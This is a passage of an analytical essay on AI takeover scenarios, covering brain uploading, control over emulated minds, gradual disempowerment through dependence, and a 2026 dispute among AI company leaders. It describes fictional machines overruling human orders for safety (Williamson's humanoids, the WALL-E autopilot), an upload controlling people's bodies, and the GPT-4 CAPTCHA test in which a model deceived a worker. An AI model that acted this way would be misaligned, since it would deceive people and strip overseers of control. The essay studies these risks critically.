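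The human-sized simulation doesn't model any particular person's brain. Its data come from magnetic resonance imaging, which can't show single neurons. The model divides the cortex into 18,432 blocks, each with about 870,000 neurons, and the scans determine only how likely neurons in one block are to connect with those in another. To save memory, the program doesn't store most of the connections but regenerates them from a random-number formula each time it uses them. The connections never change, so the model can't learn. The simulation does show that computers can handle a network of this size, which was much less clear in 2008.

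Mapping is much further behind. A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as the fly map. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The images of that piece take up 1.4 petabytes, according to Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro*. At the same rate, a whole brain would need about 2 zettabytes, or 100 million hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The best compression might cut that to under 800,000 drives, which is expensive but not absurd.

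In 2020, the largest verified map covered 25,000 neurons in half a fly's brain, so the record has grown about 6.6 times in six years. At that pace, it would reach 86 billion neurons in about 42 years. But two data points are too few to establish a trend, and costs have been falling quickly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to correct errors. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, estimates that it would now take about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy and software. He thinks the first human emulation is likely within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

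Those estimates may be optimistic, because a map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to copy it. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, the best models of the worm reproduce some of its basic behaviour but are still incomplete. Researchers can't reliably work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections, and they don't know which other details matter. Hormones and the cells that support neurons might.

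Reports of uploaded flies therefore need some care. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and plans to do the same for a mouse within two years. After the new map came out in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how these flies worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had trained on one piece of music, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

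All this makes uploading a slow way to escape from AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply a lot of trusted human thinking while AI is overtaking people. Schons took up the subject hoping that brain emulation would help AI share human values, but he has become less sure because AI is developing so quickly. If the first emulated person is still decades away, people will still have bodies for the next ten years, and uploading won't protect them from whatever machines do in that time.

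### Two claimants to one life

Even if the engineering worked, the person who paid for the upload might not be the one who woke up in the computer. In Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* (2005), Jake Sullivan has a brain defect that could kill him at any moment. A company scans his brain without damaging it and copies his mind into an android. The android goes home to live Jake's life, with his money and legal rights, while the original Jake retires to a colony on the Moon to wait for death. When doctors unexpectedly cure him, the original Jake wants his life back.

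Both the man on the Moon and the android remember agreeing to the scan. They can't be the same individual, because one could be in pain while the other felt fine. If only one of them is Jake, the man on the Moon has the better claim, since he was only scanned. If he had died a minute after the scan, the android would have been unchanged, and it is hard to see how a death in another room could make it Jake. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out an argument of this kind in "The Singularity" (2010). The argument counts against the 2008 plan, in which the scan always destroys the original.

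Gradual replacement seems much safer, and Chalmers regards it as the safest way to upload. In another of his examples, doctors replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. If they did this to Jake, they would replace about 860 million neurons at a time, and he could go home after each operation. There would be no second claimant, and no month in which Jake would seem to have died. Yet after 100 months his brain could be identical to the android's. Small steps can add up to a large change, as they do when someone goes bald one hair at a time. The doctors could also keep all the tissue they removed and put it back together, which would again create two claimants.

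In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit takes a view on which people care too much about which one is really Jake. Parfit imagined a machine that records a traveller's body, destroys it and builds a replica on Mars. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person today with the same person years ago. Almost any reliable cause of that continuity would do, including a machine. On this view, the android gives Jake nearly everything that matters in survival, and there is no deep answer to whether it is strictly the same person.

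The best reply is the case of the man on the Moon. If the pattern is what matters, he should be willing to drink a painless poison, because Jake is doing very well at home and he would lose only what had happened to him since the scan. Hardly anyone would drink it. Parfit admitted that even he found his view difficult to believe, and thought the difficulty came from a mistaken sense that a person is something more than a body, a brain and a series of experiences. That may be right, but a man about to die would find it hard to accept. Parfit's replica was also made of flesh, while an upload requires the further assumption that a computer running the right program has experiences, which Chalmers accepts and many philosophers don't.

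Susan Schneider, who discusses *Mindscan* in *Artificial You* (2019), thinks that the original would die and that the upload would be a different person, if it were a person at all. She reasons that a person is a particular thing that follows one continuous path through space, whereas a program is abstract, like an equation, and can run in several places at once. Nothing follows a continuous path from Jake's skull to the android's. In the film *The Prestige* (2006), a magician's machine creates a copy of him across the theatre, and one of the two drowns in a tank under the stage at every performance. To both the audience and the copy, the magician seems to have crossed the room in an instant.

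Gradual replacement is the strongest reply to Schneider. Jake's brain never leaves his head, so it follows a continuous path. If he survives, then a person can come to run on circuits, and it is hard to explain why the change could take 100 months but not 100 minutes. If he doesn't survive, he must have died in some month without anyone noticing, including him. Schneider can answer that the circuits might not support consciousness, and has suggested testing this by replacing part of a brain with a chip and asking whether the person notices a loss. But the test has the same weakness as Moravec's button, because a chip that copied the tissue's signals perfectly would lead the person to give the same answer whether or not consciousness had been lost.

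Neither side has a decisive argument, but the risks are unequal. A healthy person who accepts a destructive scan will lose everything if Schneider is right, but would lose little by waiting even if Parfit is right. Someone who has just died has almost nothing left to lose in this way. The main risk then is what might happen to whoever wakes up, which depends little on who is right about identity.

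### What the operator of the computer could do

An emulated mind would run on a computer that somebody has to operate. The operator would supply everything the mind saw and heard, and could pause, copy or delete it as easily as any other file. Editing what the mind believed or wanted would be harder, because the operator would have to know which connections to change, and copying a brain wouldn't by itself reveal that. But the operator could make a change in one copy, see what happened, delete that copy and try again with another.

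The same method works for ordinary persuasion. When a machine asks hundreds of strangers for help, any of them might call the police. An operator with one person's mind on a computer could start hundreds of copies, which no kidnapper or employer could do with a person who has a body. The operator could then try a slightly different approach on each copy, keep one that agreed, and delete the rest so that none of them could report the attempt.

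In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out what would happen if emulations, which he calls ems, became cheap. Employers would copy the few hundred people who were best at their jobs, perhaps millions of times each. Because anyone could make another worker by buying some hardware, wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an em. Typical ems would think about a thousand times faster than people, finishing an eight-hour day's work in 29 seconds. Many would be "spurs", copies that an em makes for a task of a few hours, after which they end or retire.

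Hanson expects competition to produce this result without a tyrant. It would favour people who like hard work and don't mind their copies ending, so most ems would accept their situation and many would enjoy it. This is a strange form of consent, because although nobody has altered what the workers want, employers have chosen, out of billions of people, those who want what suits employers, and filled the world with copies of them. Hanson also assumes that emulations will arrive before other software that can do most human jobs. That now looks unlikely, and if the other software comes first, employers would have much less use for ems.

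Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity funder Open Philanthropy, argues in "Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal" (2021) that whoever designed a virtual world could make parts of it permanent. A digital ruler would never have to die, and the software could undo any change that threatened the ruler's position. Dictatorships have usually weakened when leaders aged or officials changed their minds, so this would remove two of the main ways they end. Karnofsky thinks digital life could also go very well, because a virtual world could make violence impossible and give everyone plenty of what they needed. Both futures depend on the same power over the software, so it matters a great deal who has that power and whether anyone can take it away.

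The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer Sam Hughes under the name qntm, is about a single upload with no protection. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first successful scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, a young researcher, agrees to the scan in 2031 and later loses control over how others use it. The file spreads around the world, and people run huge numbers of copies as cheap labour. Each copy wakes up excited and eager to help, believing the scan has just taken place. According to the article, users should tell each copy that the year is 2033, because a much later date makes it ask awkward questions. Copies deteriorate as they come to understand their situation, and users replace them with fresh ones.

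The dry tone makes the story more disturbing than most accounts of torture by machine. Acevedo's users don't hate him, and they rarely need to hurt him, because they know from long experience what to tell him. He consented to one scan, but that consent couldn't cover uses nobody had thought of yet. Hughes has since explained that he was writing about how businesses treat workers when software hides them from view, and the story works well as satire of that. It also identifies a real difference between copying and other kinds of captivity, since a prisoner can escape or be released but a stolen copy remains stolen however well the original is doing.

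Supporters of uploading can reply that people with bodies are also vulnerable to others, and that laws mostly protect them. An uploaded person might own the computer, carry it around inside a robot and keep encrypted copies in several countries. This would help considerably, because the danger comes from who has access to the hardware, not from being software. But the protection would have to hold everywhere and forever, since one leak would be enough to defeat it. Uploading would also offer little protection from machines that had already taken over, because they would presumably be running the data centres. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the dead whose brains were scanned end up in data centres run by such machines.

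### An upload that controls other people's bodies

In the film *Transcendence* (2014), an uploaded mind takes control of other people's bodies. Anti-technology extremists shoot the AI researcher Will Caster with a radioactive bullet, and in the weeks before he dies, his wife Evelyn and a colleague copy his mind into a computer. Evelyn connects the upload to the internet, where it quickly makes a fortune on the financial markets. It has her build an underground data centre near a desert town and develops microscopic machines there that can heal almost any injury. Sick people who come for treatment also become very strong and are connected to Caster's network, so he can see through their eyes, speak with their mouths and use them as guards.

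These people wanted to be able to walk or see, and the film gives no sign that they agreed to let Caster control them. Like STEM in *Upgrade*, he needs a body to act through, and the people he has healed are already outside, though he could presumably have built robots with the same technology. The microscopic machines are fictional, and this part of the plot depends almost entirely on them.

The characters also disagree about whether he is Will. The colleague soon decides that he isn't, Evelyn comes to doubt that he is, and the ending suggests that he was Will all along and meant well. He can use the patients' bodies whether or not he is Will.

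Caster and Acevedo are both scans of well-meaning scientists. Acevedo's copies run on other people's computers, and the owners can switch them off. Caster chooses and pays for his own hardware, and he spreads copies of himself so widely that his opponents can't just switch him off. They stop him with a computer virus, which also brings down the internet and cuts off much of the world's electricity.

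## The view that dependence hands over control without any seizure

In *Transcendence*, people give up the internet to get rid of Caster, but many real societies might refuse to. People would keep a machine in Caster's position running because they couldn't manage without it, and its outputs would determine more and more of what they did. The machine wouldn't have to seize or even persuade anyone. Writers were making this argument about eighty years before anyone built an electronic computer.

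### Butler's domestic animals

In June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler, a young English sheep farmer who signed himself Cellarius, applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals, and that people were in effect breeding them by keeping the useful ones. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

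Butler expected the machines to look after people as a farmer looks after a horse, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He even thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state".

Later events weakened Butler's comparison with horses, but in a way that supports his argument. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers had bought tractors, though they were no less fond of horses. Butler saw that his reassurance held only until machines could reproduce without human help, which he thought was a very long way off. Much of the later argument is about what would happen once machines no longer needed people.

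The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler adds that if this is impossible, people's servitude has already begun. This doesn't follow, because people can depend on something that doesn't control them, as most people depend on farmed crops to avoid starving.

Butler says in the preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. The Erewhonians have banned most machinery because of a treatise that one of their professors wrote centuries earlier. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of three chapters that quote it, the professor admits that even the advanced machines are harmless, but he fears how fast machines are changing and wants to destroy the advanced ones while people still can. In the next chapter, he suggests that people might become parasites on machines, much as aphids live on plants. If people lost all their machines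 and the knowledge of how to make more, he writes, they would be extinct in six weeks.

The novel also argues that people come to depend on a machine because it is useful, and see no reason to get rid of it while it is harmless. By the time they have a reason, they may be unable to do without it. The Erewhonians acted early, but still fought a civil war over it that killed half the population. They then banned everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reached by haggling. Another Erewhonian writer had objected that machines are only extra limbs that people carry outside their bodies, which is close to what supporters of merging with machines say now.

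Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### Comfort in Forster, Williamson and *WALL-E*

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes in detail what a dependent life would be like, which Butler said little about. Vashti lives alone underground in a small six-sided room, where buttons bring her food, music, a bath and a bed. She knows several thousand people, gives ten-minute lectures over a kind of video link, and is horrified when anyone touches her. Her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the earth. She can find no rule against it, but thinks it "contrary to the spirit of the age".

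Nobody planned this society. A Central Committee officially runs it, but only announces changes that were coming anyway. Each worker knows one part of the Machine well and less and less about the others, until nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, Vashti complains to a committee, which promises to forward her complaint. The fault remains, and after a while she hears it as part of the tune. People get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater in the same way. Then the beds stop coming, and the committee admits that the repair apparatus itself needs repair. Soon afterwards the Machine fails completely and almost everyone underground dies.

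Forster warns that people can lose the ability to notice and repair faults in a system long before the system fails. His Machine has no goal of ruling anyone, and it doesn't outlast the people it supports. Kuno also states Butler's condition when he tells his mother that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them.

In the story, the Machine and its officials do use some force. Officials kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, because a strong person would be unhappy underground. When Kuno gets out without a permit, long white mechanical worms drag him back by the ankles. But most people never need to be forced. Kuno's mother, Vashti, finds his ideas shocking and tells him that the Machine has been merciful.

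Force plays a much larger part in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", first published in *Astounding* in 1947. Its robots, the humanoids, follow the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They arrive in a small town and offer a free trial to Underhill, who sells a cheaper kind of robot and soon goes out of business. They cook, clean and drive better than anyone, then stop people from doing these things at all because kitchen knives and cars are dangerous. Kirkus Reviews' notice of a later edition, *The Humanoids*, describes the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

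The trouble arises because the humanoids put the motto's call to guard people from harm ahead of its call to obey them. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* compares the motto with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which also require robots to obey people except when obeying would let someone come to harm. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a robot that puts safety first can refuse almost any order, including an order to go away. Unlike Asimov's robots, which usually tolerate small risks, the humanoids tolerate none.

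The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who remain unhappy. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids and tries to destroy them. After he fails, they operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and sure that he never invented anything. They say they removed a tumour that was causing delusions. Underhill quickly tells them that he is perfectly happy. Tangent Online's *Dimension X — "With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson*, about a radio version, calls the operation a lobotomy. The comparison would have been obvious at the time, since American surgeons were performing thousands of lobotomies a year by the end of the 1940s.

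This story combines dependence and seizure most closely. Kuno's captors moved his body but left his opinions alone, whereas Sledge's operation removes his wish to object. Nearly everyone else in the town can be controlled without an operation. By the time the humanoids operate on Sledge, they already own the houses and do all the work, so his anger hardly threatens them. They operate because he is unhappy, which they count as harm. In this story seizure comes after control, as in Bostrom's examples of machines that change people to make them happy.

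In Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), people have lived on a cruise ship for about 700 years, since leaving a polluted Earth. They travel in floating chairs, drink their meals and talk through screens, and they have become so heavy and weak-boned that they can hardly stand. The autopilot won't let them go home because the head of the company that built the ship secretly ordered it never to return. He died centuries ago, but the autopilot keeps following his order even after a plant shows that Earth can support life again.

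The film is more hopeful than the others about recovery. The captain becomes curious about Earth, asks the computer one question after another, then struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot to manual. The passengers return to Earth and start farming. This ending is optimistic about people who have never done physical work, but the film shows that recovery is possible because the ship still has a working manual switch and somebody wants to use it.

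### Machines too necessary to switch off

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide audience of engineers in 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired*. He quoted a passage from a book by Ray Kurzweil. Joy had found it quite persuasive before he turned the page and saw that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose letter bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but thought he still had to answer the reasoning.

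In the passage's scenario, machines become better than people at everything. People accept more and more of the machines' decisions because those decisions bring better results, though nobody means to hand over power and the machines don't seize it. Society then becomes so complicated that people can't run it themselves, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also considered that a small elite might keep control of the machines. Most people would then depend on the elite's goodwill, because the elite would no longer need their work.

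An AI system could gain control through dependence as it becomes more expensive to replace. Suppose a country lets an AI system run its power grid, and going back to human operators would cost $1 billion. If the system's decisions start to cost people $2 billion more than they think reasonable, the government will switch it off. Twenty years later, factories and hospitals have been designed around the system, the old operators have retired, and going back would cost $200 billion. The government could still switch the system off, but it would now put up with $100 billion of bad decisions because going back would cost more.

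The calculation assumes that the country can't prepare. It could keep some operators in training, or require that a second system be able to take over, and either would make switching off less disruptive. Businesses keep backup generators for a similar reason. Such precautions cost money every year and seem pointless until there is a crisis, so a government under pressure to save money may cut them.

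Stuart Russell gave the problem its usual name, enfeeblement, in *Human Compatible*. He imagined people becoming "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes this phrase. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell recommended Forster's story as a good exploration of the idea.

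Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for each of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived. They had to learn because society would otherwise have fallen apart, and schools, grades and Nobel prizes developed to reward the effort. If machines did the work, Russell thinks this effort could decline very quickly. Skills that one generation doesn't learn are also hard for the next to recover, since nobody is left to teach them. Experiments can test whether people are already losing skills to AI, but Russell's argument is that people might remain able to learn and see no reason to.

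Russell thinks a well-designed machine would help prevent this dependence. People don't want to become helpless, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to do things for them, as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. This is sensible, but the parent is in charge of the child, and a machine that decided which tasks were good for people would be exercising some of the control that Russell wants people to keep. It would also have to compete with products that did whatever they were asked, and most customers in a hurry would buy those.

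Dependence could hand over control even if every machine worked as intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) therefore classifies enfeeblement as a systemic risk, one that arises from the way AI fits into society and doesn't require any single system to misbehave. Correcting the machines' goal would help in Bostrom's case, where they do harm because they have the wrong one, but it would do much less about people who had stopped learning to run a power station.

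### A state that no longer needs wages

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shifted attention from what people can do to what institutions need from them. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, at least compared with what they might do. People partly maintain this deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to function. An employer needs workers who are healthy enough to come in, and a shop needs customers with wages to spend. In the United States, around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

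If AI does the work, the second kind of influence disappears without anyone voting to remove it. Its loss also weakens the first kind, since people without jobs can achieve little by striking. Taxes are the clearest example. A country with 10 million workers who earn an average of $40,000 and pay 30% of it in tax collects $120 billion a year from them. If AI systems later do most of the work and total wages fall by 95%, a tax on AI profits could replace the lost revenue. The state would then be as rich as before but depend far less on its workers for money.

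| Effect on the state's yearly revenue | When people do the work | When AI does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | $120 billion | $6 billion |
| Tax on AI profits | None | $114 billion |
| Loss if bad health or schooling cuts wages by a tenth | $12 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Loss if every worker strikes for a week | $2.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Loss if a company earning a quarter of AI profits leaves | None | $28.5 billion |

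Suppose a health programme that costs $5 billion a year would prevent the fall in wages. In the first case, the programme pays for itself more than twice over, so even a finance minister who doesn't care about anyone's health would approve it. In the second, it recovers only 12% of its cost, so the minister would need a reason other than the budget to want people to be healthy. One company also now matters far more to the budget than all the workers together, and the government will presumably be responsive to it.

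States have other reasons to look after people. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, but democratic governments treat them rather well because they vote. The example therefore shows only that one strong reason for looking after people would weaken, not that states would abandon them. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and elections depend on people doing their jobs. A president who ignored an election defeat would need soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some have refused in the past. If machines did those jobs, their obedience would depend on whoever designed and instructed them.

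States that get most of their revenue from oil offer a rough test, since they too can raise money without taxing many wages. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that becoming dependent on oil didn't generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive the loss of this pressure, at least for some decades. But oil states still need people to staff their offices and armies, so they don't test the full argument.

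Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would keep replacing people with AI even if many managers disliked it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may lose its customers. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only more computing power. Expectations can also encourage replacement before the AI is good enough. A student who expects machines to do all translation soon won't spend four years learning to translate, and the resulting shortage of translators gives employers another reason to use machines.

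People might become much richer as they lost control. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people earn 60 and spend them as they like. If AI made the economy 20 times larger and people's income doubled to 120, they could buy twice as much but would direct 6% of the economy instead of 60%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and think growth could easily hide it. They also describe an absolute form, in which people can no longer afford necessities. If the owners or operators of AI systems spent the other 1,880 units bidding for land and energy, the prices of food and housing could more than double, and people would be poorer than before despite having twice the money.

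"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this could end in extinction or something similar, and says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. It is fairly easy to believe that a state would become less attentive to people it didn't need. It is harder to believe that the state would let everyone starve, because that would take several more steps and people would have a chance to object at each one. Keeping everyone comfortable would also be very cheap in a wealthy enough economy. If people's old incomes totaled 60 units and output grew to 2,000, paying everyone their old income would take 3% of output.

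Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegating decisions to machines from disempowerment. People who delegate may keep the right to overrule the machine, another system to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic way back. This improves on Butler's test, which was only whether people could destroy their machines. It also makes the problem more manageable, since a government can check whether its officials could still run a benefits office by hand for a week, but can't easily check whether humanity is losing its influence.

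### Living under a machine that means well

A weak point in the economic argument is that AI systems might be designed to serve people even if no one needed human labour. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, accepts that possibility but argues that people would lose control anyway. He imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that acts in their interest. It would choose better jobs, dinners and partners for them than they would. Anyone who insisted on choosing would usually end up worse off, so people would gradually stop deciding for themselves and then become worse at making decisions.

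Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage someone's affairs. Institutions would come to distrust human decisions, as banks distrust the signature of a person under guardianship. The comparison is apt because a conservatorship can be hard to leave even for someone who functions well. A person kept from making decisions has few chances to show that they can make them. The singer Britney Spears recorded albums and performed for years in Las Vegas while her father and others controlled her money and much of her life, and a judge ended the arrangement only after 13 years.

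Krook also holds that no reward could compensate for lost autonomy. He points to American slaveholders who defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy, and to Frederick Douglass's reply that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But the slaveholders were lying about how people felt in order to profit from them, whereas Krook's AI is supposed to be benevolent. People also often give up some autonomy for other things, for example by joining an army or a monastery. Most of these choices are acceptable because people make them knowingly and can usually leave after a while. An adviser whom people could dismiss wouldn't be a guardian, no matter how good its advice was or how often they took it.

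Rousse thinks Russell and others have misidentified the main loss. In his view, losing the capacity to care about anything is a greater danger than losing knowledge and independence. By care he means being involved enough in something for it to matter, rather than affection, and he notes that drug cartels care about their business too. He describes care as a set of skills that need practice, and names four of them: noticing what deserves attention, putting a vague concern into words, committing to something without knowing how it will turn out, and coordinating with others through requests and promises.

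A woman might notice that the old man upstairs hasn't collected his post, work out what is bothering her, decide to visit him every Sunday without knowing how long that will go on, and get two neighbours to take other days. An AI assistant could do all this for her by monitoring the letterbox, writing the message, recommending a care service and arranging the schedule. The old man might be looked after as well or better, but the woman would have practised none of the four skills and might not even know his name. Rousse wants designers to build systems that help people do such things instead of doing them on people's behalf.

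The paper offers a way of judging designs rather than evidence that care is declining. History gives some reason to think that people freed from some tasks may simply care about other things. European aristocrats left cooking, cleaning, farming and often the raising of their children to other people, and many of them cared intensely about politics, horses, art and their own honour. However, they still had to win arguments, command soldiers and arrange marriages, and Rousse worries about systems that would help with those as well.

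Rousse's account would also explain why people might not resist. The rough test for control is whether the outcome would have been the same if the person had objected. In a society where nothing mattered much to anyone, nobody would object, and the machines would never have to overrule anyone. Williamson's humanoids needed surgery to stop people from objecting. If Rousse is right, a very convenient assistant might have the same effect over a few generations, although every designer and parent would have to keep making the same mistake for all that time.

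### Whether people would let it happen

Most of these scenarios contain little opposition. This is the main objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August by Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to build up until society collapses. He finds both too close to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In both, he argues, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Losing influence makes people lose more of it, and nobody organises a political party, burns down a data centre or passes a law that works.

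Jedlička lists several ways society could change the course of events. People act on what they believe about a technology, and the belief alone can have large effects, as when customers ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Movements form against a technology, and others form to oppose those movements. Countries adopt the technology at different speeds and can learn from one another's mistakes. People who feel that something threatens their freedom often resist it, a reaction psychologists call reactance. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that expectations of advanced AI could cause before the AI arrived.

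Societies have given up technologies they relied on before. Germany got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last reactors in April 2023, after decades of protest, though many engineers thought it a mistake. But the closure took more than twenty years, and Germany could replace the power with wind, solar, coal and gas. Shutting down AI systems that did most of a country's work would be harder if the only substitute were people who had never learned to do that work.

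The paper that Jedlička criticises already contains the best reply to him. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice what is happening and try to stop it, but they think these attempts could fail because losses in one area weaken resistance in the others. Voters might want the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A country that restricted AI anyway might fall behind one that didn't. The argument therefore holds even if people resist, provided that they lose, and the paper gives reasons to think that their position would get worse the longer they waited.

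This answers only part of the objection, because it explains why opposition might fail late in the process but not why it would fail early, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. People would have the most power then, and mass unemployment would give them a strong reason to use it. Butler's professor made the same point about timing, and his readers fought a war over it. Jedlička's weakest claim is that the scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, which is true of nearly any scenario. His stronger claim is that anyone who proposes one has to explain how people would lose, and the 2025 paper does so only in outline.

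Conflict wouldn't necessarily help people keep control, either. Jedlička counts attachment among the forces that could change events, but attached users may take the machine's side. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored access for paying customers within days. Those users had had the product for about a year. A politician who proposed switching off an assistant that had run people's households for twenty years would probably face a much larger campaign, which no machine would have to organise.

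### The dispute of November 2026

In all these accounts, people drift into dependence without deciding to. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand over power on purpose. In "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", published on 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

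Amodei called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd", according to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The two accounts are partly compatible, since some employees can hold a view that their chief executive doesn't share. Everyone involved, including the rivals who spoke up for human control, had a commercial interest in how the story looked.

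The dispute was about authority, meaning who makes a decision and who can reverse it, so "free will" is a slightly misleading name for it. A passenger in a driverless car has as much free will as a passenger in a taxi. Amodei's distinction is a good one for a single car, because driving is life-critical but the passenger still chooses the destination and can take the bus next time.

The distinction between giving AI a task and giving it control becomes harder to apply as the tasks add up. Suppose a city lets AI systems assess benefit claims, assign school places, plan police patrols and draft the budget. Each of these is a task, and the council can overrule any of the systems. If the council reviews 10,000 recommendations a month and spends six minutes on each, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. A council with only one reviewer will approve most of them unread. Nobody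 will have decided that AI should govern the city, and each system will still be doing only the task it was given.

People who favour a deliberate handover can point out that it would require a decision. Voters could debate it, limit it to certain subjects, and insist that it expire after five years unless they renewed it. Those are real advantages over drifting into dependence. But the expiry date would protect people only if officials could still do the work afterwards, so the city would have to keep paying and training them to do what the machines were already doing better.

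## The view that these stories are a poor guide to the risk

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both think AI is extremely dangerous, worry that fiction draws attention to the wrong dangers because a realistic story may not attract an audience. For example, a film about a council that approves benefit claims without reading them would probably not sell many tickets, even if it described the future better than *The Matrix* does. The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang object for a different reason. They think the fear of machines taking control is itself a fiction, and that it obscures who is responsible for what machines do.

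### Good-story bias

Bostrom described good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). He supposes that people judge which futures are plausible partly by what they have seen in films and read in novels. Writers choose scenarios that make good stories, so those scenarios come to seem more familiar and more real than dull ones. He argues that anyone who notices this should consider dramatic scenarios less likely, and dull ones more likely, than they seem. His example of a dull scenario is humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and no successor. This would be less entertaining to watch than human heroes beating an army of robots, but he thinks it may be much more probable.

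Correcting for the bias toward scenarios that make good stories makes machine control through implants or pods seem less likely, and control through dependence, in which little happens for a long time, seem more likely. The correction may also raise the estimate of the total risk. Bostrom suggests that existential risks as a group could be more probable than people think, presumably because many of the scenarios they overlook leave no survivors to tell a story about.

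The argument is a reason to lower one's estimate of the chance of a robot war, but it doesn't establish by how much. It also depends on fiction shaping people's intuitions, which Bostrom supposes but doesn't establish. A scenario's dullness isn't evidence for it either, since most dull scenarios will never happen.

The same preference for drama can distort accounts of real events. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences about the test in which GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Harari said the model found the website and approached the worker by itself. He left out the researchers who operated the browser, which made the story more exciting. One host called the example terrifying, and another programme's audience gasped. The article calls the story wildly misleading.

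### Generalising from fictional evidence

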